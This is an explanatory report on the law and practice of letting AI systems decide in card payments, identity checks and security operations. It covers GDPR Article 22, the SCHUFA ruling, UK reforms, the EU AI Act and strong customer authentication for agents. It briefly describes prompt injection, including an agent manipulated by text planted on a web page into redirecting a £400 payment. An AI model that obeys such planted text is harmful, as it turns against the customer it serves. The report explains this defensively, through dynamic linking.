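# Delegating decisions to AI systems in payments, digital identity and cybersecurity: what law and security allow to be automated

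## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI system in payments, identity or security?

Payment firms, identity services and security teams all use software to make decisions, such as whether to let a payment through, whether a person's face matches their passport, or whether to cut a laptop off from the company network. A delegated decision is one that an AI system makes and puts into effect without a person approving that particular case. Banks have delegated some decisions this way for decades. More recently, firms have begun to deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps through tools or accounts, and their customers can now subscribe to their own agents. Whether the law allows a decision to be delegated, and who pays when it goes wrong, depends a good deal on which part of the decision the software handles.

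### One card payment, in four steps

Suppose a woman in Leeds orders a £400 camera from an online shop at eleven at night, on a phone she bought that week. Three parties besides her and the shop take part in the payment. The shop's bank, called the acquirer, collects card payments for the shop. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between banks and sets the rules they follow. The woman's own bank, called the issuer, gave her the card. Both banks are payment service providers (PSPs), which are licensed firms that hold payment accounts or carry out payments. The shop's request goes through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, and a yes or no usually comes back within a couple of seconds. The banks settle the money between themselves later.

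The issuer's part breaks down like this:

1. **Detect.** A model compares the order with her past spending and with known frauds, and produces a score for how suspicious it looks. The new phone and the late hour push the score up.
2. **Recommend.** A rule turns the score into a proposed course: approve, decline, or ask her for more proof first.
3. **Decide.** The bank commits itself to one of the three.
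4. **Carry out.** The bank's system sends the answer back and, if it is a yes, sets £400 of her balance or credit limit aside.

Nobody at the bank does anything while this happens. Beforehand, staff choose the model and set the score above which it declines a payment. Afterwards, they look into some of the payments it flags, ring customers, handle the dispute if the payer says she never ordered a camera, and decide whether to close an account. The only person likely to take part during the payment is the payer herself, if her bank asks her to confirm the order under strong customer authentication, the EU and UK rule that payers prove their identity with two independent factors.

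Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because in software the recommendation often is the decision. A fraud model's score is a recommendation when it goes to an analyst's queue, but if the same score automatically triggers the message that declines the payment, the bank has delegated the decision. Knowing that a bank "uses AI for fraud" therefore tells an outsider little. The outsider also needs to know what happens between the score and the action, and what exactly the staff approved. Whoever set the threshold approved a policy for millions of payments but did not review the camera purchase.

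Automation alone is not delegation in this sense. A standing order pays the same rent to the same landlord each month, so the bank's computer only carries out a choice the tenant has already made. By contrast, an agent instructed to find a cheaper broadband contract and switch to it has to choose the supplier, the price and the timing.

### How closely a person is involved

People in all three fields talk about a human "in" or "on" the loop, but they do not always mean the same thing. This report uses the terms as follows.

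With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts alone while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. Under **full automation**, the system acts alone and nobody watches closely enough to step in. People review the results afterwards through samples, statistics and complaints.

Having a person approve every card payment is nearly impossible. A bank with five million card payments a day (an invented figure) would need about 1,700 employees working eight-hour shifts every day to spend ten seconds on each one, and shoppers would still have to wait at the till. If software decides the clear cases and sends one payment in a thousand to an analyst, who spends five minutes on it, about 52 people are enough. Nearly every real arrangement combines automated and human decisions in this way, with the level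 of human involvement depending on the amount, the type of action and the system's confidence in its decision.

On-the-loop oversight also has a limit, because the person watching can stop an action only if it lasts longer than they take to react. A single card approval is over in a second, so no one can stop it. The person can switch off a model that has started making errors, but some payments will already have gone through. A block on a laptop stays in place until someone lifts it, so a person who reviews a mistaken block an hour later can still undo most of the damage.

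### What identity services and security teams decide

Identity checks have three parts, which firms often buy from different suppliers. **Identity proofing** establishes that an applicant is the real person they claim to be, before a firm issues an account or credential. It typically happens once. The applicant photographs a passport and takes a selfie, and software compares the two and looks up the name in other records. **Authentication** confirms at every return visit that the person is the account holder, using a password, a fingerprint or a code on a phone. **Authorisation** determines what the person may do once logged in, such as see the balance, pay an existing payee or add a new one.

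An AI agent that holds its owner's password will pass authentication even though it is not the owner, and the bank learns nothing about what the owner allowed the agent to do.

The word "authorisation" is also confusing because payments people use it in at least three other senses. A card issuer authorises a payment when it approves the shop's request. In payment law, a payment is authorised if the *payer* has consented to it, and that largely decides who bears the loss from fraud. A regulator authorises a firm by granting it a licence. An issuer can therefore approve a payment that is unauthorised in law, as happens when a thief successfully uses a stolen card.

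A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Laptops, servers and cloud accounts constantly send it records, and detection software raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as an employee's account logging in from two continents within an hour. An analyst then works out whether the alert is real and how far any intruder has got, and decides whether to force a new password, disable the account, isolate a machine from the network or wake up the person responsible for the server. Later the team removes whatever the intruder left behind and writes up what happened.

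The four steps also apply here. Software has long taken all four for small, familiar threats. Antivirus programs delete or quarantine infected files without asking anyone, and mail filters discard messages. But the decision to disconnect the machine that runs a bank's payments has traditionally gone to a person, usually a senior one.

### Why the three fields face the same problem

Automated decisions in payments, identity and security are all made quickly and in large numbers. That speed is the reason to automate them, but it also creates risk. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Reuters that agents bring new risks mainly because of "the ability for something to be done at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025).

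When a system wrongly allows something, the firm may be unable to undo it. An instant bank transfer arrives in seconds, and a thief can move the money on before the victim notices. (A card payment is easier to reverse because the cardholder can dispute it.) An impostor who gets past identity proofing gets a genuine account in someone else's name. Once an intruder has copied files, the firm cannot take them back. Blocking whenever the system is in doubt, and letting people sort it out later, also does harm. A false positive, meaning a legitimate payment, person or action that a system wrongly flags or blocks, may stop someone's rent payment or leave a traveller without their only card. Isolating the wrong server can take down a service for every customer. Waiting for a person to approve a response is also risky when an intruder is spreading through a network.

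Attackers also study the decisions. Card thieves make small purchases to see what passes, and impostors can submit one altered photograph after another. Because software is consistent, a gap that works once will work again, perhaps thousands of times, before a person sees the pattern. Agents are open to a new attack, prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent follow their instructions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups of them. It lists the growing sophistication of agents among the developments that make cyber and operational risk a more prominent threat to financial stability.

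Finally, somebody has to account for each decision afterwards, to a customer who complains, an auditor, a regulator or a court. A manager can ask a human analyst why she blocked an account, but when software blocks it, the firm depends on the audit trail. This is the set of records from which an independent reviewer can establish what was decided, by what, on which data and under whose authority. Rusu said the FCA would rely on existing rules to hold bosses responsible, including the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm.

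Speed and volume favour full automation, but a person's approval matters more when nobody can undo the action. A single rule for a whole field, such as "fraud decisions may be automated" or "security actions need sign-off", therefore rarely suits every decision in it.

### A firm's own AI and a customer's agent

"Agentic AI" covers both a firm automating its own decisions and a customer sending an agent to deal with the firm, and the two raise quite different questions. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of AI's future in retail finance, says that firms are moving from systems that recommend to systems that act, and that consumers will soon gain agents that act for them. As both sides delegate more, the review expects the risk to shift from harm inside one firm towards harm across the system.

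A bank that automates its own decisions chooses the model or supplier, sets the model's limits, and can keep whatever records it wants. But when a customer uses an AI agent to deal with the bank, the customer chooses and instructs the agent, and the company that built it may not have a financial licence. The bank just receives an instruction, and may not even know that software sent it.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which went online in November, covers both arrangements. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI system whether the firm built it or bought it, and expects them to understand how much autonomy it has. For customers' agents, the guidance mostly lists questions a firm must answer for itself: how it will establish that it is dealing with an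 agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and where the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. It warns companies that build agents that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for a licence.

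The regulator starts from a settled rule about who is responsible for a firm's own AI, but firms told the UK government that they were unsure who is responsible for customers' agents. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) records "significant uncertainty" over liability and consent, along with worries about fraud in automated payment flows. It concludes that existing frameworks are not yet clear enough on responsibility when several agents and third parties are involved.

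Both arrangements can occur in a single transaction. If the woman in Leeds had used an agent to buy the camera, the agent would have decided to pay and the issuer's fraud model would have decided whether to allow the payment. The woman would have delegated the first decision and the issuer the second, and a dispute over the £400 would need records of both.

### How much firms and customers have delegated so far

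The best current figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth industry survey by the Bank and the FCA, published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises the main results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the samples and scope changed between surveys. The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

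| Use of AI agents | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Agents support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. The 2% figure, about two of the 105 firms, is a poor measure of delegation. Agents that execute actions within preset rules, which 46% of firms have, may well be making delegated decisions too if no one approves each case. The agent figures also exclude the older fraud models that have long been declining cards.

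Definitions probably also explain much of the gap between this survey and one by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. The trade site CIO Dive reports that the alliance found agents at 62% of financial firms, and that 93% of those firms give them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the financial firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the British survey. The samples differ, but a gap that large suggests that "autonomy" had a much looser meaning in one questionnaire than in the other. A third survey, which was global, found that over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% were past the pilot stage. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, suggests that the 21% are mostly fintechs that do well-defined, repeatable tasks and have regulatory rules and risk limits built into their products.

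In the British survey, productivity and coding agents are the most common. Some 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers, and no more than 9% use them, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. So most firms are keeping agents, as opposed to conventional models, away from decisions that cost customers money.

However, oversight lags behind policy. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full-survey firms have firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half report ongoing monitoring. A firm without ongoing monitoring can hardly claim to have a human on the loop. Outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material, so firms will often have to answer for decisions made by systems they did not build.

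On the customer's side, the products are newer. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, names Meta's Muse as their rival. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and opened them to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. There is some demand. The government's adoption plan quotes the Mills Review's finding that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, especially where choices feel complex or high-stakes. That finding measures what people say they would accept, which may differ greatly from what they will do with their own savings.

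In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the British regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications have already explained how existing law applies to personal agents.

The products themselves leave some of the four steps to the user. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy unasked, but starts a refund request only once the owner approves. The dot detects and recommends on its own, leaves the decision to its owner, and then carries it out.

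## Which general laws limit automated decisions, and what do they leave free?

No general law in the EU, the UK or the US forbids firms from letting software make decisions. The limits that apply across payments, identity and security come mainly from two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts some decisions about people, whatever technology is used. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that build or use certain AI systems. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions, and the UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. The US has no general federal law of either kind, so the limits there come from state law and the rules for each industry.

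### The ban in GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's overview, ties the rule to human dignity because it keeps people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision".

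The GDPR's ban on automated decisions applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU interprets the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score.

A firm can have a person approve every action and still be making solely automated decisions in law. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. A person who simply approves whatever the model proposes does not count. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each payment would struggle to meet this standard.

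A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the end of a contract or the refusal of a state benefit. "Similarly significant" is much vaguer. The GDPR's examples, in recital 71, are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Under the 2018 guidelines, significance depends on whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something. By these criteria, declining the £400 camera payment is probably too minor, because the woman in Leeds can use another card or ring her bank. Declining her rent payment could be significant, and freezing her whole account for three weeks almost certainly would be. There is no fixed threshold in pounds or hours, and the bank's fraud model lacks most of the information needed to tell whether a decision is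 significant.

The GDPR protects only living people, so neither a company whose payment fails nor a server has rights under Article 22. Much of what a security team automates therefore falls outside the article's ban, although locking an employee out of every work system for a month might fall under it.

### When a firm may decide automatically anyway

Article 22 has three exceptions. A firm may make a significant decision by automated means alone if:

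- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law that applies to the firm authorises it, and that law also protects the person's rights; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Recital 71 gives fraud monitoring and the security and reliability of a service as examples of purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. A bank that relies on this exception to automate fraud checks still has to find a law that authorises them, because the recital itself gives no general permission.

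Otherwise it will probably argue that the decision is necessary for a contract. That argument is strong for an instant payment, which nobody could review in the few seconds available. It is weaker when software refuses to open an account, because an employee could look at the application the next morning.

Under each exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 itself requires these safeguards for the contract and consent exceptions, and the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must also provide them. None of these safeguards requires human involvement before the decision, so a bank with a valid exception can let its software refuse a customer, provided that an employee with real power to change the result reviews the refusal if the customer objects. The firm must also tell people that it makes such decisions and,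 on request, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Automated decisions based on sensitive data need a further justification. The GDPR's special categories include biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, and regulators treat a face match against a passport as using such data. If software refuses an applicant on such data alone, the firm needs one of the three exceptions and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is valid only if people can refuse it without losing out, so a firm relying on it usually has to offer another route, such as a check by a member of staff.

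### A score can be the decision

In the *OQ* case, usually known as SCHUFA, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

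The CJEU rejected that last argument. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the lender drew "strongly" on the score, which played a determining role in the refusal, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an Article 22 decision. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

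The court left the German judges to decide whether national law gave SCHUFA an exception. Those judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how lenders used scores but not how anyone produced them.

In the four-step camera payment, the legal decision can therefore occur as early as step 1, where a model produces a number. Many suppliers in identity and fraud prevention are in a similar position to SCHUFA. A company that rates how well selfies match passports, or sells a risk score for new account applications, can say that its client decides. But if clients nearly always follow the score, and the person loses something important as a result, the supplier may legally be making the decision and need its own exception.

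It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit. The judges limited their answer to circumstances like those in the case, and the only measure they gave was "almost all cases". The judgment leaves unclear whether a client that follows a score 70% of the time draws on it strongly. A fraud score is also often one of several inputs, including the client's own rules, so it may be hard to show that the score determined the result. A firm can count how often its staff depart from the score. If they hardly ever do, the firm has little basis for claiming that they exercise judgement.

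### Has the EU changed Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of changes to the EU's digital laws, both known as the digital omnibus. One has become law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and the EU's laws on aviation safety and machinery, but not the GDPR.

The wider package does include Article 22. The Commission proposed to reword it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, which would change its tone more than its substance. A second change, which would matter more to firms, would let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That would remove the main objection to letting software refuse an account. For now, firms should work from the original text, which Eduverse's reference page *Automated individual decision-making* lists as still in force in the EU.

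### The UK's looser rule

The UK has already gone further. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions. In *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, the law firm Hogan Lovells considers the new rule, together with greater freedom to reuse personal data for training AI, the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

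For most decisions, a British firm no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent before it lets software decide. It needs a lawful basis for using the data, as it would for any processing, and it must have safeguards. Article 22C requires the firm to:

- give people information about significant automated decisions it has taken about them;
- let them make representations;
- let them obtain human intervention; and
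- let them contest the decision.

These safeguards are close to the EU's, so the practical difference is what a firm has to justify beforehand. The charity Public Law Project objected to this in evidence to Parliament while the Act was still a bill. It argued that the bill removed an existing right for all decisions except those using special category data, and risked missing a chance to improve the safeguards.

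Two restrictions survive, and both affect firms in these three fields. One concerns special categories of data. If a significant automated decision relies even partly on such data, the firm needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either a contractual need or legal authority. An automatic refusal based on a face match is therefore about as hard to justify in the UK as in France.

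The other restriction, in Article 22B, forbids solely automated significant decisions if the processing relies, even partly, on a recognised legitimate interest. The 2025 Act created this lawful basis, which spares a firm from having to weigh its own interests against the person's. Preventing crime is a recognised interest, so a fraud team could easily rely on this basis without noticing the restriction. A bank that wants its software to freeze accounts unaided has to choose another basis. If it chooses ordinary legitimate interests, it has to weigh its interests against the customer's.

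The new articles also define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result. This incorporates part of the reasoning in SCHUFA, which does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit. The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not "entirely automated" if a person merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The different wording suggests that a decision by a bank or employer is still solely automated if a person could have stepped in but did not.

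Ministers can change much of this without a new Act. Under Article 22D, they can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful, and that certain kinds of decision are or are not significant. For instance, they could specify whether declining a card payment ever counts as a significant decision. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, opened a consultation on updated guidance, Erskine-Fox notes.

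A firm with customers in both the UK and the EU has to follow both sets of rules. Unless it wants to run two systems, it will probably design for the stricter EU rules.

### What is on the AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act classifies systems mostly by their purpose, whereas Article 22 applies according to a decision's effect on a person. Systems with certain purposes count as high-risk, which brings duties on logging, human oversight, accuracy and documentation. The Act allows high-risk systems and does not generally require a person to approve each decision they make. Three entries in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, relate closely to the work of payment firms, identity services and security teams, and each has an exception.

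**Credit.** The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A model that checks card payments for fraud would be off the list even without this exception, because it does not assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The exception mainly helps a lender that uses AI to spot forged payslips or stolen identities in loan applications. If the lender also uses the fraud score to help set how much it lends or at what price, the system has a second purpose, and the exception probably no longer covers it.

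The credit entry appears under a heading about access to essential private services, but only the uses listed below that heading count, and access to a bank account is not itself a listed use. Software that refuses a current account is therefore on the list if the reason is a poor credit score, but not if the reason is a suspected false identity.

**Biometrics.** The list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be, such as the usual one-to-one comparison of a selfie with a passport photo. Some identity services also search each selfie against a gallery of known fraudsters. This one-to-many comparison goes beyond confirming a claim. It may still fall outside the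 list because the applicant takes part actively and the identification is arguably not "remote", but the firm would have to make that argument separately.

**Critical infrastructure.** The list includes safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Digital infrastructure here includes data centres, cloud services and internet exchanges. The Act takes the term from an EU directive that treats banking as a separate sector, so a bank's payment system does not fall under this entry simply because it is important.

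Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Its examples of systems that do qualify are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. This exclusion is legally weaker than the other two, which are in Annex III itself, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

The 2026 amendments strengthened the case for leaving security software out of the high-risk category. Under the new definition, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that isolates an infected laptop does not have that purpose. According to the Official Journal, the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than was justified.

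However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that a system still qualifies as high-risk if its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a water company lets a security agent disconnect pump controllers that seem to be under attack. The agent's only purpose is cybersecurity, but disconnecting the wrong controller could harm people. Recital 55 suggests that this agent is not high-risk, while the failure test suggests that it is, so the company would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

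A separate entry in Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or make decisions about promotion and dismissal, and the cybersecurity carve-out does not mention employment. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could therefore be high-risk, especially if managers use the scores for discipline.

Suppliers can sometimes argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does narrow or preparatory work. They cannot argue this for a system that profiles people, and credit scoring does so by its nature.

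### The delay to December 2027

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force six days earlier and postponed them (reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. According to the Official Journal, the duties were postponed because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to supervise them.

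The new date is certain. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the duties to begin only once it confirmed that the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Neither this summary nor Orrick's reports any change to the credit or biometric exceptions.

A supplier that lawfully puts a system on the market before the December 2027 deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers of credit-scoring software a reason to launch before the deadline and then change the design as little as possible. It will also lead to arguments over retraining, because lenders update their models regularly and someone will have to decide when an update counts as a significant change.

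Parts of the AI Act already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend the bans on certain practices or the duties on makers of general-purpose models, and that the transparency duties generally began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Under those duties, people must be able to tell when a bank's customer service agent is an AI system, unless it is obvious. Firms must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although Cuatrecasas explains that the amended duty no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

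The Act bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, which comes close to covering fraud prevention. A recital clarifies that the ban does not extend to analytics that look for fraud by companies in suspicious transactions. A fraud model is therefore less likely to fall under the ban if it scores what someone has done with an account rather than what sort of person they seem to be.

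Until December 2027, the main legal limits on an EU lender that refuses loans automatically are Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling. The AI Act will then add duties on how the lender builds and runs the system, but the lender will still need a GDPR exception to automate refusals.

### British regulators on agents that act alone

The UK has no AI Act and relies on its existing regulators and laws. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) told firms in a joint statement on personal agents that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of whoever deploys it. A few weeks earlier, the ICO had warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when the technology acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

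On 16 November the four regulators followed this with a letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers. It describes their joint work and, according to the DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that some firms had been constructive but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He thinks the government is the one lagging. He knows of nobody senior in government who has published a position on how agents may use public services on a citizen's behalf, and he worries that the norms for those services will become a subset of the norms for shopping.

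The statement and the letter don't create new law. They make it harder for a company to blame the agent, but the company can still dispute that it was responsible. The EU and UK rules on automated decisions assume that an organisation is deciding something about a person. When a customer's own agent buys a camera or switches her broadband, the transaction has a legal effect on her, but she requested it.

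If the agent's provider controls how her data are used, the purchase may well count as a significant automated decision by the provider. In the EU the provider would then need an exception, which her contract or explicit consent might supply. In the UK it would have to offer her human intervention and a way to contest the decision, though these would be of little use if the ticket is non-refundable. None of these articles mentions agents. Albu reports that the FCA worries most about agents that, like this one, go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale.

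### Typical decisions under these laws

The table assumes that software makes each decision alone. The GDPR entries depend on how seriously the decision affects the person, and neither the EU nor the UK has set a threshold for this. Other laws may be stricter, notably the EU's anti-money-laundering rules, which require human intervention in some decisions about customers.

| Decision | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A–22D | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
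|---|---|---|---|
| Decline one card payment as suspected fraud | Usually outside the ban; needs an exception if the consequences are serious | Allowed; safeguards needed if the consequences are serious | Not high-risk |
| Refuse a loan because of a credit score | Needs an exception, and so may the company that calculates the score | Allowed with safeguards | High-risk |
| Refuse an account because a selfie does not match a passport | Needs an exception, plus explicit consent or a public-interest law | Needs explicit consent, or a public-interest basis plus contractual need or legal authority | Not high-risk if the system only verifies identity |
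| Refuse or freeze an account on suspicion of fraud | Needs an exception | Allowed with safeguards, but not on the basis of a recognised legitimate interest | Not high-risk unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Isolate an employee's laptop for an hour | Almost certainly outside the ban | Almost certainly not significant, so no special safeguards | Not high-risk if the system is solely for cybersecurity |
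| Suspend an employee because of an insider-threat score | Needs an exception | Allowed with safeguards | Probably high-risk, under the employment entry |

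## Can an AI agent authorise a payment for a customer?

An AI agent cannot authorise a payment in its own right in the EU, the UK or the US, because software is not a legal person and cannot give consent. But a customer can consent in advance to payments that an agent chooses later. If one of those payments goes wrong, the customer's claim against the bank depends mostly on whether that consent covered the payment, and partly on how the bank authenticated the customer.

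### Consent and authentication are separate tests

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 let a payer consent to a single payment or to a series, and any payment outside that consent is unauthorised. The EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, has almost the same test. The payer must consent in the form agreed with the bank, such as a PIN, a tap in an app or a signed instruction. If the payer withdraws consent to a series, any later payment in it is unauthorised.

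This test does not require the payer to look at each payment. If the woman in Leeds told an agent in March to buy a camera for up to £400 when the price dropped, her consent would still cover the purchase in May.

A payment can pass authentication, the bank's check that it is dealing with the account holder, without the payer's consent. For instance, a thief may trick someone into reading out a security code. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2, treats authentication and consent separately. According to a recital in its final text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a record of strong customer authentication (SCA) should not necessarily be enough to prove that the payer authorised a payment. If a customer disputes a payment made by an AI agent, the bank therefore cannot be sure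 of winning by showing that the customer once scanned a fingerprint.

### How SCA ties a payer to one payment

Banks must apply SCA when a payer logs in to an account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does something else remotely that carries a risk of fraud, such as adding a payee. For online payments, they must also tie the authentication to a specific amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking. If the woman in Leeds buys the camera herself, it works like this:

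1. The shop's checkout sends her bank the amount, £400, and the shop's name.
2. The bank shows her both, usually in its app.
3. She supplies two factors from different categories: something she knows (a PIN), something she has (her registered phone) or something she is (her fingerprint).
4. The bank's system generates a code that works once, for £400 and for that shop. She may never see it.
5. The bank accepts the payment only if the amount and payee still match the code. If either has changed, the code is invalid and she has to authenticate again.

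An agent causes problems at steps 2 and 3. It may choose the shop and the price while its owner is asleep, so there is nobody to show them to. It can store a password and control a registered phone, but it has no fingerprint. An agent with enough of its owner's credentials might still pass the check, but the two factors would no longer show that the owner was present. The owner may also have broken the duty to keep their credentials safe, and under UK law a payer who does so through gross negligence can bear the whole loss. According to *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, none of the current rules explicitly provides for authentication initiated by a non-human.

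Dynamic linking is also a good defence against a manipulated agent. If text planted on a web page makes the agent redirect the £400 to another account, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. Removing the link for convenience also removes this protection.

### Four ways to fit an agent into SCA

One option is for the customer to complete SCA once, while setting up the agent. The bank or card network then issues a token, which stands in for the card number and works only within set limits. Freshfields suggests tokens that expire, cover a limited range of actions and carry proof of the earlier SCA. Card networks have announced similar tokens with spending controls. Customers then don't have to hand over their passwords, but this does not solve the problem of dynamic linking. When the woman in Leeds creates a token for "a camera, up to £400", the code can't be linked to a shop because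 none has been chosen yet. Her SCA covers only the token's setup, so the later purchase needs either its own SCA or an exemption.

The EU's technical standards exempt some online payments from strong customer authentication (SCA). Banks can skip SCA for payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. They can also skip it for payments of up to €500 that their analysis rates as low-risk, provided that their fraud rates are low enough. The purchase of a camera, for example, might qualify. But banks do not have to apply these exemptions, even if a customer asks. Under PSD2, if the payer's bank does not require SCA and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, a payer who has not acted fraudulently bears none of the loss, so a bank that uses exemptions to let agents make payments takes on that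 risk.

The customer can also authenticate to add a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries held by her bank, and the bank can then skip SCA for payments of any amount to that payee. This suits an agent that regularly pays the same businesses, such as an electricity company or a plumber. It doesn't help an agent buy from new sellers, because every change to the list requires SCA, so the agent cannot add them. A separate exemption for recurring payments is narrower, since both the payee and the amount must stay the same.

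Companies can delegate more payments to an agent than consumers can. The standards exempt dedicated corporate payment systems from SCA if consumers cannot use them and the regulator is satisfied that they are as secure as SCA. A company's agent could send payments through such a system, including payments to new suppliers.

A third suggestion is to treat agents' purchases as merchant-initiated transactions. A gym charges its members this way when a member authenticates once, on agreeing to the arrangement, and the gym then triggers each payment without the member doing anything. SCA does not apply to the later charges because the payer does not initiate them. If an agent's purchases counted as merchant-initiated, a shop could store the customer's card and charge it whenever the agent placed an order.

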